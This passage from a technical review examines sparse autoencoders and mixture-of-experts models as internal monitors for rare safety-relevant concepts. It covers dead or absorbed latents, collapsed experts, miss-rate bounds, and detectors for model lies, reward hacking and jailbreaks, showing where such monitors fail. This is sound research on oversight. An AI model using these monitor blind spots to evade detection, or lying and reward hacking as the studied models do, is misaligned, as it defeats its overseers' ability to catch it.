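Latents with a low similarity score can still have the same meaning. Xu and colleagues examined the latents that fired on "apples" in a sentence about liking apples and hating oranges. Two latents in the same expert represented Apple, the technology company. They also fired on the wrong meaning of the word, which in a monitor would be a false alarm.

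They also found that a small group of experts handled most of a set of 1,500 past-tense verbs, and took this as a sign of specialization. The same pattern would appear if those experts handled most text of any kind, so the test needs a comparison with other text. Xu and colleagues do not report how many latents were dead.

### Reusing the model's own router

An SAE for an MoE model can reuse the model's own router. Bistras and Johnson (2026) tested this in *The Router Already Knows* on one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which runs eight of 128 experts on each token. They gave each expert its own bank of 512 latents to reconstruct that expert's output. The SAE uses only the banks of the experts that the router selects, and at most four latents fire in each. It therefore scores 4,096 of its 65,536 latents on each token and activates at most 32.

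Three control designs tested whether matching banks to experts mattered. Two assigned banks by router rank, regardless of which experts had run, so one bank handled each token's highest-scoring expert, another the second-highest, and so on.

| How the SAE chooses banks | Total latents | Latents scored per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| By expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 51.8% |
| By router rank, large banks | 65,536 | 65,536 | 48.1% |
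| By router rank, small banks | 4,096 | 4,096 | 45.8% |
| By expert, with the matching reshuffled for each text | 65,536 | 4,096 | 38.7% |

The SAE that matched banks to experts did best, even against a control with the same number of latents that scored 16 times as many of them per token. Part of its advantage may come from the fact that each expert's output lies in a space of at most 704 dimensions, out of the model's 2,816, so a bank that serves a single expert has fewer directions to learn. Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much this contributed. They also did not test whether the latents were interpretable or whether different banks had learned the same concept, and they did not report how many latents were dead.

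This design can pass an imbalance in the model's router on to the dictionary. If an expert received only 0.01 per cent of tokens, its 512 latents would have about 1,000 of the 10 million training tokens to learn from. If an expert never ran, its whole bank of latents would be dead, but this would not create a gap in monitoring, because the expert would have no output. In a Switch SAE, by contrast, an unselected expert may contain the only latent for a concept that is present in the activation.

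The design uses a different kind of quota, which reserves latents for each expert without making any of them fire. Common concepts handled by other experts cannot take over those latents, which could help a rare concept if it always reaches a specialized expert. If that expert receives 0.1 per cent of all tokens, a one-in-a-million concept makes up one in 1,000 of its inputs. With an even load, each expert receives 6.25 per cent of tokens, and the concept makes up only one in 62,500. The load balancing that keeps experts in use therefore reduces this benefit. Bistras and Johnson's experiment cannot show whether such a concept would get a latent, since it would have occurred only about ten times in their training data.

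## Do active units and balanced loads show that units work?

Developers judge most of these remedies by how many latents are dead or how evenly the router loads the experts. In both fields, researchers have found units that look healthy by these measures but do little or fail at their apparent job.

### Experts that receive tokens and contribute nothing

In the clearest case, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) masked (switched off) whole layers of experts in models with 60 billion and 180 billion parameters, and the models' quality barely changed. The smaller model has 31 MoE layers, each with one shared expert that runs on every token and 768 routed experts, eight of which run on each token. Biases kept the load balanced.

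In the lower MoE layers, the norm of the routed experts' weights (a measure of their overall size) grew at first, then fell to less than a tenth of its starting value. Each expert multiplies its input by two matrices, combines the results and multiplies them by a third matrix, so if all three shrink to a tenth, the output shrinks roughly a thousandfold. In effect, an affected layer was left with only its shared expert. Yet training and validation loss kept falling normally, and the load looked balanced.

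The immediate cause was the optimizer, AdamW. Leaving out some corrections, it updates a weight *w* as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}+\lambda w\right)$$

Here *m* is a running average of the gradient, *v* is a running average of its square, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which was 0.1 in these runs. The constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. But gradients in the lower experts were so small that $\epsilon$ dominated the denominator and suppressed the updates, while weight decay continued at full strength.

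Suppose a weight of 0.02 has a steady gradient of size $10^{-11}$ that favours a larger weight. The size of the fraction is then about 0.001, while the decay term is 0.002, so the weight shrinks anyway. With $\epsilon=10^{-12}$, the size of the fraction is 0.91, which outweighs the decay.

Jin and colleagues tried this smaller $\epsilon$ and also Muon, an optimizer that rescales each weight matrix as a whole. Both kept the experts' norms healthy, but performance on downstream tasks did not improve accordingly. They conclude that the small gradients had a deeper cause. In the first few thousand steps, the upper layers can learn not to rely on the experts in lower layers. After that, little gradient reaches those experts, whatever the size of their weights.

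Their remedy is a temporary extra loss early in training, which trains the first MoE layer's output to predict the next token without the layers above. The lower experts then have to learn something useful, and the upper layers come to depend on it. In the 180-billion-parameter model, the researchers used this loss for only 4,000 of 135,000 steps. It prevented the collapse, improved validation loss and load balance, and raised scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two tests of knowledge and reasoning, by 2.8 and 4.8 points. The extra loss also trains the router and the rest of the lower layers, so preventing expert collapse may not account for the whole gain.

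Jin and colleagues' audit of open models suggests that the failure is not confined to designs like their main model, which they deliberately made sparser, narrower and deeper than most to expose it. They also found collapsed layers in MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max. In some layers of Kimi K3, the balancing bias overrides the router's first choice for more than 70 per cent of tokens and occasionally promotes experts that the router's scores rank below 400th. Those experts may still serve the tokens well, since they trained under the same biases, but the balanced load cannot show whether they do.

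Motif Technologies' technical report *Motif 3* (2026), on a model with 384 routed experts per layer, also warns that an expert can keep receiving tokens while its contribution vanishes. The developers compared the smallest output-weight norm in each layer with the median. They consider a ratio above 0.8 typically healthy and a sharp fall below 0.5 a sign that an expert may be dying. This check can find one failing expert among healthy ones. But if every expert in a layer shrank together, as in Jin and colleagues' models, the ratio could stay near 1. The developers also compared the size of the routed experts' combined output with the shared expert's, which should reveal a collapse of the whole layer.

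### Starved and redundant experts

In July 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues distinguished two kinds of wasted expert. Starved experts receive too few tokens to learn from, while redundant experts receive their full share of tokens, but several respond to similar tokens and never develop distinct roles. In models with about 50 billion parameters trained with AdamW, early layers were more prone to redundancy and later layers to starvation.

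Li, Jin and colleagues calculate the maximal violation, or MaxVio, both from token counts, as described earlier, and from the total routing weight each expert receives. Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each of 100 tokens to two of them. Fifty tokens go to both experts 1 and 2, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other 50 go to both experts 3 and 4, with weights of 0.5 each. Every expert receives 50 tokens, so MaxVio by token count is zero. But the total weights are 45, 5, 25 and 25, so MaxVio by weight is (45 − 25)/25 = 0.8.

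The second version shows that expert 2 has little influence. But both versions are zero if the router gives interchangeable experts equal weights, so neither detects that redundancy. The second version can also miss an expert whose output has shrunk to almost nothing, because that expert can keep a large routing weight.

Li, Jin and colleagues looked for redundancy by measuring the gap between the scores of the first and eighth experts selected for a token. A small gap means the router has no strong preference among them, though their outputs could still differ. Motif Technologies compared the outputs directly by averaging each expert's output over its tokens and measuring the cosine similarity between the averages. It treats a highest similarity below 0.5 as typically healthy and one above 0.8 as severe redundancy.

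Balancing may add to redundancy. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) observes that the balancing loss spreads tokens more evenly across experts, which may make the experts less distinct. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) tested balancing on data generated by a known set of experts. As the balancing penalty grew, the models used more of their experts, but fewer training runs succeeded, even when the true experts were equally common.

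The same experiment shows a limit of masking. Models without balancing kept their accuracy when the researchers retained only about as many experts as had generated the data, while strongly balanced models needed nearly all of their experts. Removing an expert from a balanced model therefore reduced accuracy, even though there were more experts than distinct jobs. The experts were simple linear models with a limited training budget, so the effect may be weaker in language models.

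### A latent with unexpected exceptions

A latent can also be active but fail to fire on some inputs that fit its label. In absorption, for example, a specific latent fires in place of a general one.

Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 1 for words beginning with S, and its second is 1 for the word "short". Then "short" gives (1, 1) and other S-words give (1, 0). A dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) uses both latents for "short", and their outputs add up to 2. A dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) uses only the second latent, with an output of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every word exactly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty and uses one fewer of the top *k* places for "short". The first latent in that dictionary can have the encoder row (1, −1), which gives an output of 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short".

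Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in *A is for Absorption* with four synthetic concepts and four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned each of them perfectly. They then made one concept, present in 5 per cent of inputs, occur only alongside another, present in 25 per cent. All four latents were alive, but the latent for the more common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer concept was present, so it missed a fifth of its cases.

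They found the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, where the latent for S-words had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". The latent for "short" was only about a fifth as aligned with the S direction as the S latent was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting it to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S direction from that latent before setting it to zero.

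Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Changing the number of active latents did not solve the problem. SAEs with few active latents tended to miss cases, while those with many tended to give false alarms.

A latent for deception could have similar exceptions. For example, if fraud had its own latent, the deception latent might not activate on forged invoices. First letters are much easier to define and label than deception, so we cannot tell from these tests how common such exceptions are for safety-relevant concepts.

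In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified pair of latents that both the ReLU design's sparsity penalty and top-k selection favour absorption when reconstruction is equally good. They add a penalty when latents with similar directions share a concept across a batch. This reduced absorption while preserving reconstruction. The mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88 per cent of the absorption pairs they checked.

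### Latents that lose their place

Even a latent that responds to the right concept can miss cases because other latents outscore it. Suppose a latent scores 0.52 on a sentence and the strongest latent left out of the top *k* scores 0.50. If a paraphrase lowers the first score to 0.49 and leaves the other unchanged, the first latent drops out of the top *k*, although the evidence for its concept has hardly changed.

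The paraphrase tests by Huang and colleagues show how common such narrow margins are. When they raised *k* from 32 to 128 in their GPT-2 SAEs, the share of examples where the scores on either side of the cutoff differed by less than 0.01 rose from 10 to 54 per cent. The latents closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for those furthest above it. Rare latents became less reliable as *k* rose, even though the reconstruction error in the largest dictionary fell from 1.35 to 0.89.

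Latents can also be lost without being outcompeted. Huang and colleagues note that with a large *k* the cutoff is often below zero, so a latent with a negative score can remain in the top *k* and still output nothing.

Adding information can also displace latents. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the latents active on a noun before and after adding up to five adjectives, as when "shovel" becomes "yellow shovel". The set of active latents changed much more than people would judge the concept to have. They point out that top-k SAEs cannot avoid such losses, because each new latent that fires must displace another. However, the language model may itself represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel, so some changes may come from the model and not the SAE.

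### Latents that depend on the random seed

Researchers can also check whether a latent reappears when they retrain the SAE with a different seed, the number that sets its random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30 per cent of the latents in a 131,000-latent dictionary for Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds. Top-k SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity.

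In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. They counted two latents as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Unstable latents, which had a match in at most 5 per cent of the other runs, fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens. That is about 18,000 firings in 10 million tokens, so a count of dead latents would not include them.

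The researchers then removed latents and measured the damage. Removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower firing rate. This suggests that most unstable latents matter little individually. But the test measures average damage, and removing a good detector of a rare concept would also have little effect on the average.

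The best reason not to dismiss unstable latents is that, as a group, they covered much the same directions in every run. For example, suppose the first section's dictionary of three directions, spaced 120 degrees apart, is rotated by 60 degrees. Each new direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest old one, so none of them match, although both dictionaries cover the same plane. Similarly, when a concept's latent disappears in a new run, a combination of other latents may still represent the concept. But a monitor's operator would have to find that combination after each retraining.

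Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that dictionaries can be much more consistent than the 30 per cent figure suggests. They pair the latents of two dictionaries one to one and report an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 for top-k SAEs on language-model activations. Many latents can still lack a good match when the average is high. If 70 per cent of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.38, the average would also be 0.80.

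In a synthetic test with 16 concepts, Song and colleagues found that top-k SAEs matched the true concepts much better than ReLU SAEs did, with scores of 0.97 and 0.63. But they gave the SAE as many latents as there were concepts and set *k* to the true number of active concepts, and nobody knows either number for a real language model.

### Comparison with random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether common quality scores can distinguish learned latents from largely random ones. Its synthetic data contained 3,200 concepts in a 100-dimensional space, with frequencies ranging from about one in 16 inputs to one in 300,000. Four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents, explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the concepts, and the fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered concepts were among the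 most frequent.

For language models, the researchers added a less restricted version of the frozen SAEs described earlier. Its decoder directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B, this version explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary SAE. In a test of whether written descriptions of latents could predict when they fired, it scored 88 per cent and the ordinary SAE 90 per cent. Even an SAE with a completely frozen decoder could match the ordinary one at detecting labelled concepts from a single latent, with 70 per cent accuracy.

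The gentler version is only partly random, because a latent that starts at right angles to a concept can still turn until its cosine similarity with the concept is 0.6. Completely frozen SAEs did clearly worse on some tests. They explained only about 60 per cent of the variance, and with a frozen encoder only about 30 per cent of latents had descriptions that were more than 70 per cent accurate. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict against SAEs. A high score is weak evidence that a dictionary has learned the model's concepts if a largely random dictionary scores nearly as well.

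### Tests for each failure

Each failure can escape the usual measures but has a test that can expose it:

| Failure | Measures that can look normal | Test that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' outputs vanish | load, training loss | mask all routed experts in a layer |
| Experts duplicate one another | load | compare outputs; mask experts singly and in groups |
| A specific latent absorbs part of a concept | firing rate, reconstruction error | measure recall on labelled examples of many kinds |
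| A latent falls below the cutoff | firing rate, reconstruction error | measure recall on paraphrases |
| A latent depends on the seed | firing rate | retrain the SAE and compare |
| Latents are close to random | dead latents, quality scores | compare with frozen SAEs |

Masking suits experts because they are meant to improve the model's predictions, but masking them one at a time can mislead. If two experts have the same function, removing either may change little, while removing both may raise the loss considerably. Average loss can also hide an expert's value on rare subjects. If masking an expert raises the loss by 5 on one token in a million, the average rises by only 0.000005.

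Masking a latent shows what it does when it fires, but monitoring also requires knowing when it fails to fire. Setting the S latent to zero on "short" changes nothing, because its output there is already zero. Recall, the share of a concept's cases on which the latent fires, measures these failures. *SAEBench* (2025) counts absorption only where a probe on the model's activations correctly identifies the first letter. This avoids penalizing the SAE when the activations may not contain the information.

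Recall can also mislead if the examples are too similar or the operator looks only at the average. *SAEBench* describes a latent that fires on 95 per cent of words starting with S but misses an arbitrary 5 per cent. If all the missed cases are the word "short", the latent has a recall of 95 per cent overall and zero on that word. An operator would need to test different kinds of cases separately, and test text without the concept to count false alarms.

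A unit must be used at least sometimes to work, but passing the usual tests of activity or load balance is neither necessary nor sufficient. An expert can be valuable with far less than an even share of tokens, and a perfect detector of a one-in-a-billion concept will usually count as dead in a sample of 10 million tokens. The experts in Jin and colleagues' lower layers received balanced loads but contributed almost nothing, and the S latent fires on most S-words but never on "short".

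## What can be guaranteed about a rare safety-relevant concept?

A guarantee about a monitor has to specify the concept, the inputs covered, the largest share of cases the monitor might miss, and the confidence level for that figure. For example, an operator might want to claim with 95 per cent confidence that five named latents catch at least 99 per cent of English requests to a certain model for help with bioweapons. The guarantee also has to limit false alarms, because a latent that fires on every token would catch every case but be useless as a monitor.

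The number of dead latents plays no part in such a statement. What matters most is whether the operator has examples of the concept.

### Known concepts and the rule of three

Suppose the operator tests the monitor on *n* independent examples of the concept, and its true miss rate is *m*. The chance that it catches them all is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that a perfect test result leaves plausible:

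$$m_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the monitor catches all of 300 varied examples, its miss rate is at most about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, by the statistical rule of three. One miss in 300 raises the bound to 1.6 per cent, and three misses raise it to 2.6 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent requires 3,000 examples without a miss.

The bound depends on the number of examples, not the concept's frequency, but examples of a rare concept are hard to collect. A one-in-a-million concept occurs about 300 times in 300 million tokens, and the operator can't use the latent itself to find those occurrences, because that would find only the cases where it activates. In practice, people often write the examples or generate them with a model, and the bound then covers only cases like those.

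The rule assumes that the test examples are a random sample of the cases that arise in deployment. Suppose 5 per cent of real cases are in French, and the latent misses all of them. A test on 300 English examples could find no misses and give a bound of 1 per cent, although the true miss rate is at least 5 per cent. A random sample of 300 real cases would almost certainly have included some French ones. Three hundred slight rewordings of one request are also much weaker evidence than 300 separate requests.

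Testing each kind of case separately exposes such gaps but weakens the bounds. With 300 examples divided evenly among ten kinds and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate for any one kind is about 10 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence about all ten at once, the bound for each rises to 16 per cent.

The operator must also choose the latents and their thresholds before the test. If 1,000 candidate latents each miss 2 per cent of cases, on average about two of them will detect all 300 examples by luck. Selecting the best latent and reporting its result on the same examples would therefore understate its miss rate.

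The same arithmetic bounds the false-alarm rate. If the monitor raises no alarms on 3 million varied tokens without the concept, that rate is at most about one in a million. If the concept itself appears only once in a million tokens, this still allows about one false alarm for every real case.

### Tests on deception, reward hacking and topics

Experiments on deception show how badly a detector can perform when the test differs from the training examples. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained classifiers on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie from a benchmark of answers by open-weight language models. One set of classifiers took as input the raw activations of Gemma-2-27B as it processed each answer, and the other took the 131,072 latents of an SAE at the same layer.

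The table gives the AUROC for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is for a classifier trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. Its inputs were the activations after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

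| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE latents | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The SAE gave no clear advantage, and many scores are close to chance. Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether the small differences were statistically significant. The gap between the last column and the others matters more. It suggests that the activations contained usable evidence of most of these lies, but the classifiers had learned to recognise a different kind. At the default threshold, the SAE classifier caught only 13 per cent of the denials of hazardous knowledge, and the raw-activation classifier caught 32 per cent. A miss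 rate measured on the kind of lie used in training would have been a poor guide to these cases.

Detection works better when training and test resemble each other. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, on examples of reward hacking, or on mixtures of the two. They trained SAEs and classifiers only on the two pure versions, then averaged the classifiers' scores over all tokens in a response and all monitored layers. On the mixtures, the monitor achieved F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95 against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers.

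This is useful evidence that a monitor can transfer to new versions of a model. But reward hacking was common in the SAEs' training data, so the result isn't evidence about rare concepts. The comparison with GPT-4o also doesn't show whether a classifier on raw activations would have done as well.

Mallagundla and Patel compared SAE latents with raw activations as inputs to monitors for seven business topics. The monitors label each token that a Gemma 3 model generates. Both inputs worked about equally well, with the best F1 scores around 97 per cent for each. The advantage of SAE latents was that monitors could be smaller. Those using a fixed set of 1,500 latents had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, compared with up to 20.7 million for those using raw activations.

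However, the choice of latents mattered. On the 4-billion-parameter model, one monitor scored 87.4 per cent when it used the latents with the largest total activation, and 96.4 per cent when it used latents that the researchers chose with topic labels. Choosing the most active latents would be even riskier for a rare concept, because its latent would have a low total activation even if it worked perfectly.

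The same monitors had no label for jokes or small talk. When the researchers inserted these into responses, the monitors usually labelled them as news, because every token had to get one of the seven topic labels. Some monitors became less confident on the inserted text, but one design was about as confident there as on the listed topics.

### What a silent latent is worth

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows why an operator has to test whether a latent fires rather than rely on its decoder direction. Bal trained a small model that represents 22 concepts well in eight dimensions, then trained SAEs with 128 latents on it. For each concept, Bal found the latent whose decoder direction was most similar to the concept's, ignoring the sign, and gave the SAE 500 inputs that contained only that concept.

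In a deliberately poor SAE, with *k* = 13, the matched latent never fired for 17 of the 22 concepts (77 per cent). Bal's abstract gives this figure as a share of the latents that passed a similarity threshold of 0.9, but it is a share of all 22 concept-latent pairs, most of which fell below the threshold. In a stricter rerun, 18 pairs passed and 3 of those latents never fired. In a good SAE, with *k* = 4, all 22 pairs passed and 2 latents never fired.

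The good SAE's failures occurred because the model stored some concepts as pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE had only one latent for each pair. If the two directions are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a latent with encoder row (1, 0) scores 1 on one concept and −1 on the other, and ReLU turns the −1 into zero. The latent can therefore never detect the second concept, even though the absolute cosine similarity between them is 1. Checking the sign of the similarity would expose this failure, but only a firing test would reveal a latent that keeps falling outside the top *k*.

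Bal also used 83 hand-written concepts to audit a published SAE for GPT-2. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, even at a lower threshold of 0.5, and for one of those seven, the latent never fired on the concept's test prompts. Seven matches are too few to estimate a failure rate for real dictionaries.

Bal advises against triggering any automated action from a latent's activation alone, "or its absence". The rule for updating probabilities shows what absence is worth. If the monitor has miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, its silence changes the odds that the concept is present as follows:

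$$\text{odds after silence}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{m}{1-f}$$

If *m* is at most 1 per cent and *f* is tiny, the concept is at least about 100 times less likely when the latent does not fire. If the latent never fires on the concept, *m* is 1 and the absence of firing carries no information. An operator cannot tell these situations apart without measuring *m*. Bal recommends repeating the tests after every retraining of the SAE.

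### Concepts nobody has listed

Without a named concept, an auditor has no examples with which to measure a miss rate, but can still estimate how often unfamiliar things occur. The standard tool for this is the Good–Turing estimate.

Suppose an auditor reads ten randomly chosen conversations and notes the subject of each. Five are about coding, three about translation, one about medicine and one about locks. Two subjects appeared exactly once. If $N_1$ is the number of subjects seen once in *n* conversations, the estimated chance that the next conversation has a new subject is

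$$\hat{M}_0=\frac{N_1}{n}=\frac{2}{10}=20\%$$

If the auditor had skipped the conversation about locks, that subject would have been unseen. Two of the ten conversations each cover a subject that none of the other nine cover, which suggests that about one conversation in five brings up a new subject. Statisticians call the total frequency of everything not yet seen the unseen mass.

Even a small unseen mass can include dangerous subjects. Suppose an auditor has classified 100,000 conversations and found ten subjects exactly once, which gives an estimated unseen mass of 0.01 per cent. If the model has 10 million conversations a day, about 1,000 of them will be on subjects the auditor has never seen. Those subjects could be unusual hobbies or nerve agents, and the estimate does not distinguish between them.

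A better formula cannot rule out one very rare subject either. A subject that comes up once in a billion conversations has only a 0.01 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000, so the auditor would almost always see the same data whether or not the subject existed.

The estimate also depends on someone recognising each subject. If the auditor instead lists the latents that fired in each conversation to save time, a concept without a latent is never counted, even if it appears in the sample. The result then estimates the number of unseen latents, not the number of concepts missing from the dictionary.

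Interpreting dead latents can still help. Suppose 2,000 latents each fired exactly once in a window of 10 million tokens. The latents that did not fire at all should together produce about 2,000 firings in the next 10 million tokens, so some of them may detect something rare. If no latent fired exactly once, the silent ones are more likely to be permanently dead. This estimate assumes that firings are independent. When rare subjects cluster in a few documents, counting documents is safer than counting tokens.

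### Reconstruction error as a warning

If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, the concept's contribution to the activation may end up in the reconstruction error. A rare concept would barely change the average error over all tokens, but an operator could look for individual tokens with unusually large errors. Whether this works depends on what else the error contains.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error is predictable. In SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, a linear function of the activation explained 70 to 95 per cent of the token-to-token variation in the error's squared length, and 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error vector itself. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. A large error therefore often indicates a kind of text that SAEs always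 reconstruct badly.

An operator who subtracts this regular part to make the signal cleaner could also remove the missing concept. In the middle layers, this part, which a linear function could predict, shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. Engels and colleagues infer that the predictable part contains the concepts that larger dictionaries would learn.

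*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the view that an SAE's reconstruction error contains concepts an SAE could have learned. On clinical text, general-purpose SAEs for Gemma-2-9B left more linearly predictable structure in their error than SAEs trained on clinical text did. This fits the results for Specialized SAEs, but the comparison requires a known subject.

Theory also suggests that an unremarkable error should not be reassuring. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which an SAE gains nothing by altering an existing latent to include a missing concept. A concept can stably remain in the error if it varies widely while each latent is inactive. In the paper's tests of SAEs trained on web text, the clearest violations of these conditions came from code, where latents for formatting in web text responded to whitespace. Checking for violations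 can therefore reveal some missing structure, but a concept can satisfy the conditions and still be missing.

A missing concept may increase the error by too little to be detected reliably. Suppose squared errors on ordinary tokens are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and a missing concept adds 0.09. Flagging every token with an error above 0.39 would catch half of the concept's occurrences, but also flag 18 per cent of ordinary tokens. If the concept occurs once in a million tokens, that is more than 350,000 false alarms for each occurrence caught.

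The evidence is more encouraging for inputs that differ from normal in many ways at once. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) tested this on 40 categories of images. A standard detector had an AUROC of 0.872 with the full representation, 0.870 with the reconstruction error alone and 0.837 with the SAE's reconstruction alone. A monitor that used only the latents would have discarded useful evidence of these anomalies.

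For language models, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the error with the rarity of the latents that fire:

$$F(\mathbf{x})=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here *s* is the median squared error on the SAE's training tokens, and $p_i$ is the fraction of those tokens on which latent *i* fires. A latent that fires once in 1,000 tokens adds 6.9 times its output to the second term, while one that fires on half of all tokens adds nothing. A concept with no latent of its own can raise this term only if it makes other latents fire.

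Suresh and colleagues report that successful jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, stand out as unfamiliar, but so do spelling mistakes. When they trained a small model on children's stories without typos and then put a typo in every word, nearly 30 per cent more latents fired on average. The signal thus marks unfamiliar input, whether or not it is dangerous. A well-written dangerous request might look more familiar than a harmless question full of typos.

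### Learning what safe inputs look like

Another approach is to model safe inputs and flag whatever differs from them. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested this on six language models, each with about 206,000 safe examples. They recorded each model's activation at the last token of its response and converted it into SAE latents.

The simpler method groups the safe examples into clusters and keeps only the latents that fire most often on safe data. It scores a new response by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre. The other method adapts the SAE to each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as the score. The unsafe test data consisted of requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks.

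The table shows how many unsafe cases each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 5 per cent of safe cases. The mixture model describes safe activations as a blend of bell-shaped clusters and uses no SAE. Only the supervised probe was trained on unsafe examples.

| Model | Mixture model on raw activations | Adapted SAE | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 66% | 69% | 96% |
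| LLaMA3 8B | 38% | 45% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 58% | 96% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 73% | 72% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% | 64% | 94% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 34% | 36% | 88% |

Detecting many unsafe inputs without having seen any is an achievement, but the SAE hardly improved on the mixture model. The results also don't show that the dictionaries covered rare concepts. The simpler method discards rarely used latents, so it can recognise an unsafe input only by its effect on commonly used ones. If one response in a million is dangerous, flagging 5 per cent of safe responses would also produce about 50,000 false alarms for each dangerous response.

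Unfamiliar harmless text caused a larger problem. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless data absent from training, the simpler method's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, which means the method tended to score a random harmless input as more suspicious than a random unsafe one.

Adjusting the scores within each cluster, using 1 per cent of the unsafe data and 1 per cent of the new harmless data, largely solved this. The AUROC of the two methods rose to between 0.96 and 0.99, and the adapted SAE slightly outperformed the supervised probe on every model. A few labels can therefore improve detection considerably. But the correction needs labelled examples of both kinds, and the result does not show that the detector would recognise a danger unlike any in those examples.

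### Discovering concepts and watching for them

These results bear on a dispute about how SAEs should be used. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. They cite a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers on SAE latents did no better than classifiers on raw activations, even when labels were scarce, noisy or unbalanced. Peng and colleagues suggest this is partly because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation.

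*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found such a gap in images. A supervised classifier reached an F1 score of 0.998, while the best combinations of latents reached 0.897 for a top-k SAE and 0.752 for a ReLU SAE. The methods differed in supervision, so the size of the gap does not fairly measure what the SAEs lost.

Other results favour SAEs even for known concepts. Mallagundla and Patel cite work by Gallifant and colleagues in which latents outperformed raw activations on safety classification and transferred from a smaller Gemma 2 model to a larger one. They also report that Rakuten's SAE classifiers for personal data, trained on synthetic text, transferred to real traffic better than other probes. Losing information can help if a classifier would otherwise have used it to fit quirks of its training set. Peng and colleagues acknowledge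 that positive results are increasing, especially when cost matters.

The case for using SAEs for discovery rests on tasks whose goal is to find the relevant concept. For example, researchers have used SAEs to find which concepts in a headline predict how many people click on it. The user provides the headlines and click counts, and candidate concepts such as surprise come from the SAE's dictionary. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the user could not have specified it beforehand, even if it is familiar once named.

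That sense of "unknown" is too narrow for safety monitoring. The headline study had a measured outcome to search against, and its dictionary had a latent for the answer. An operator looking for an unforeseen danger may have no record of harm to search against. The search is also limited to concepts that the dictionary has learned, and very rare concepts are the least likely to have a latent.

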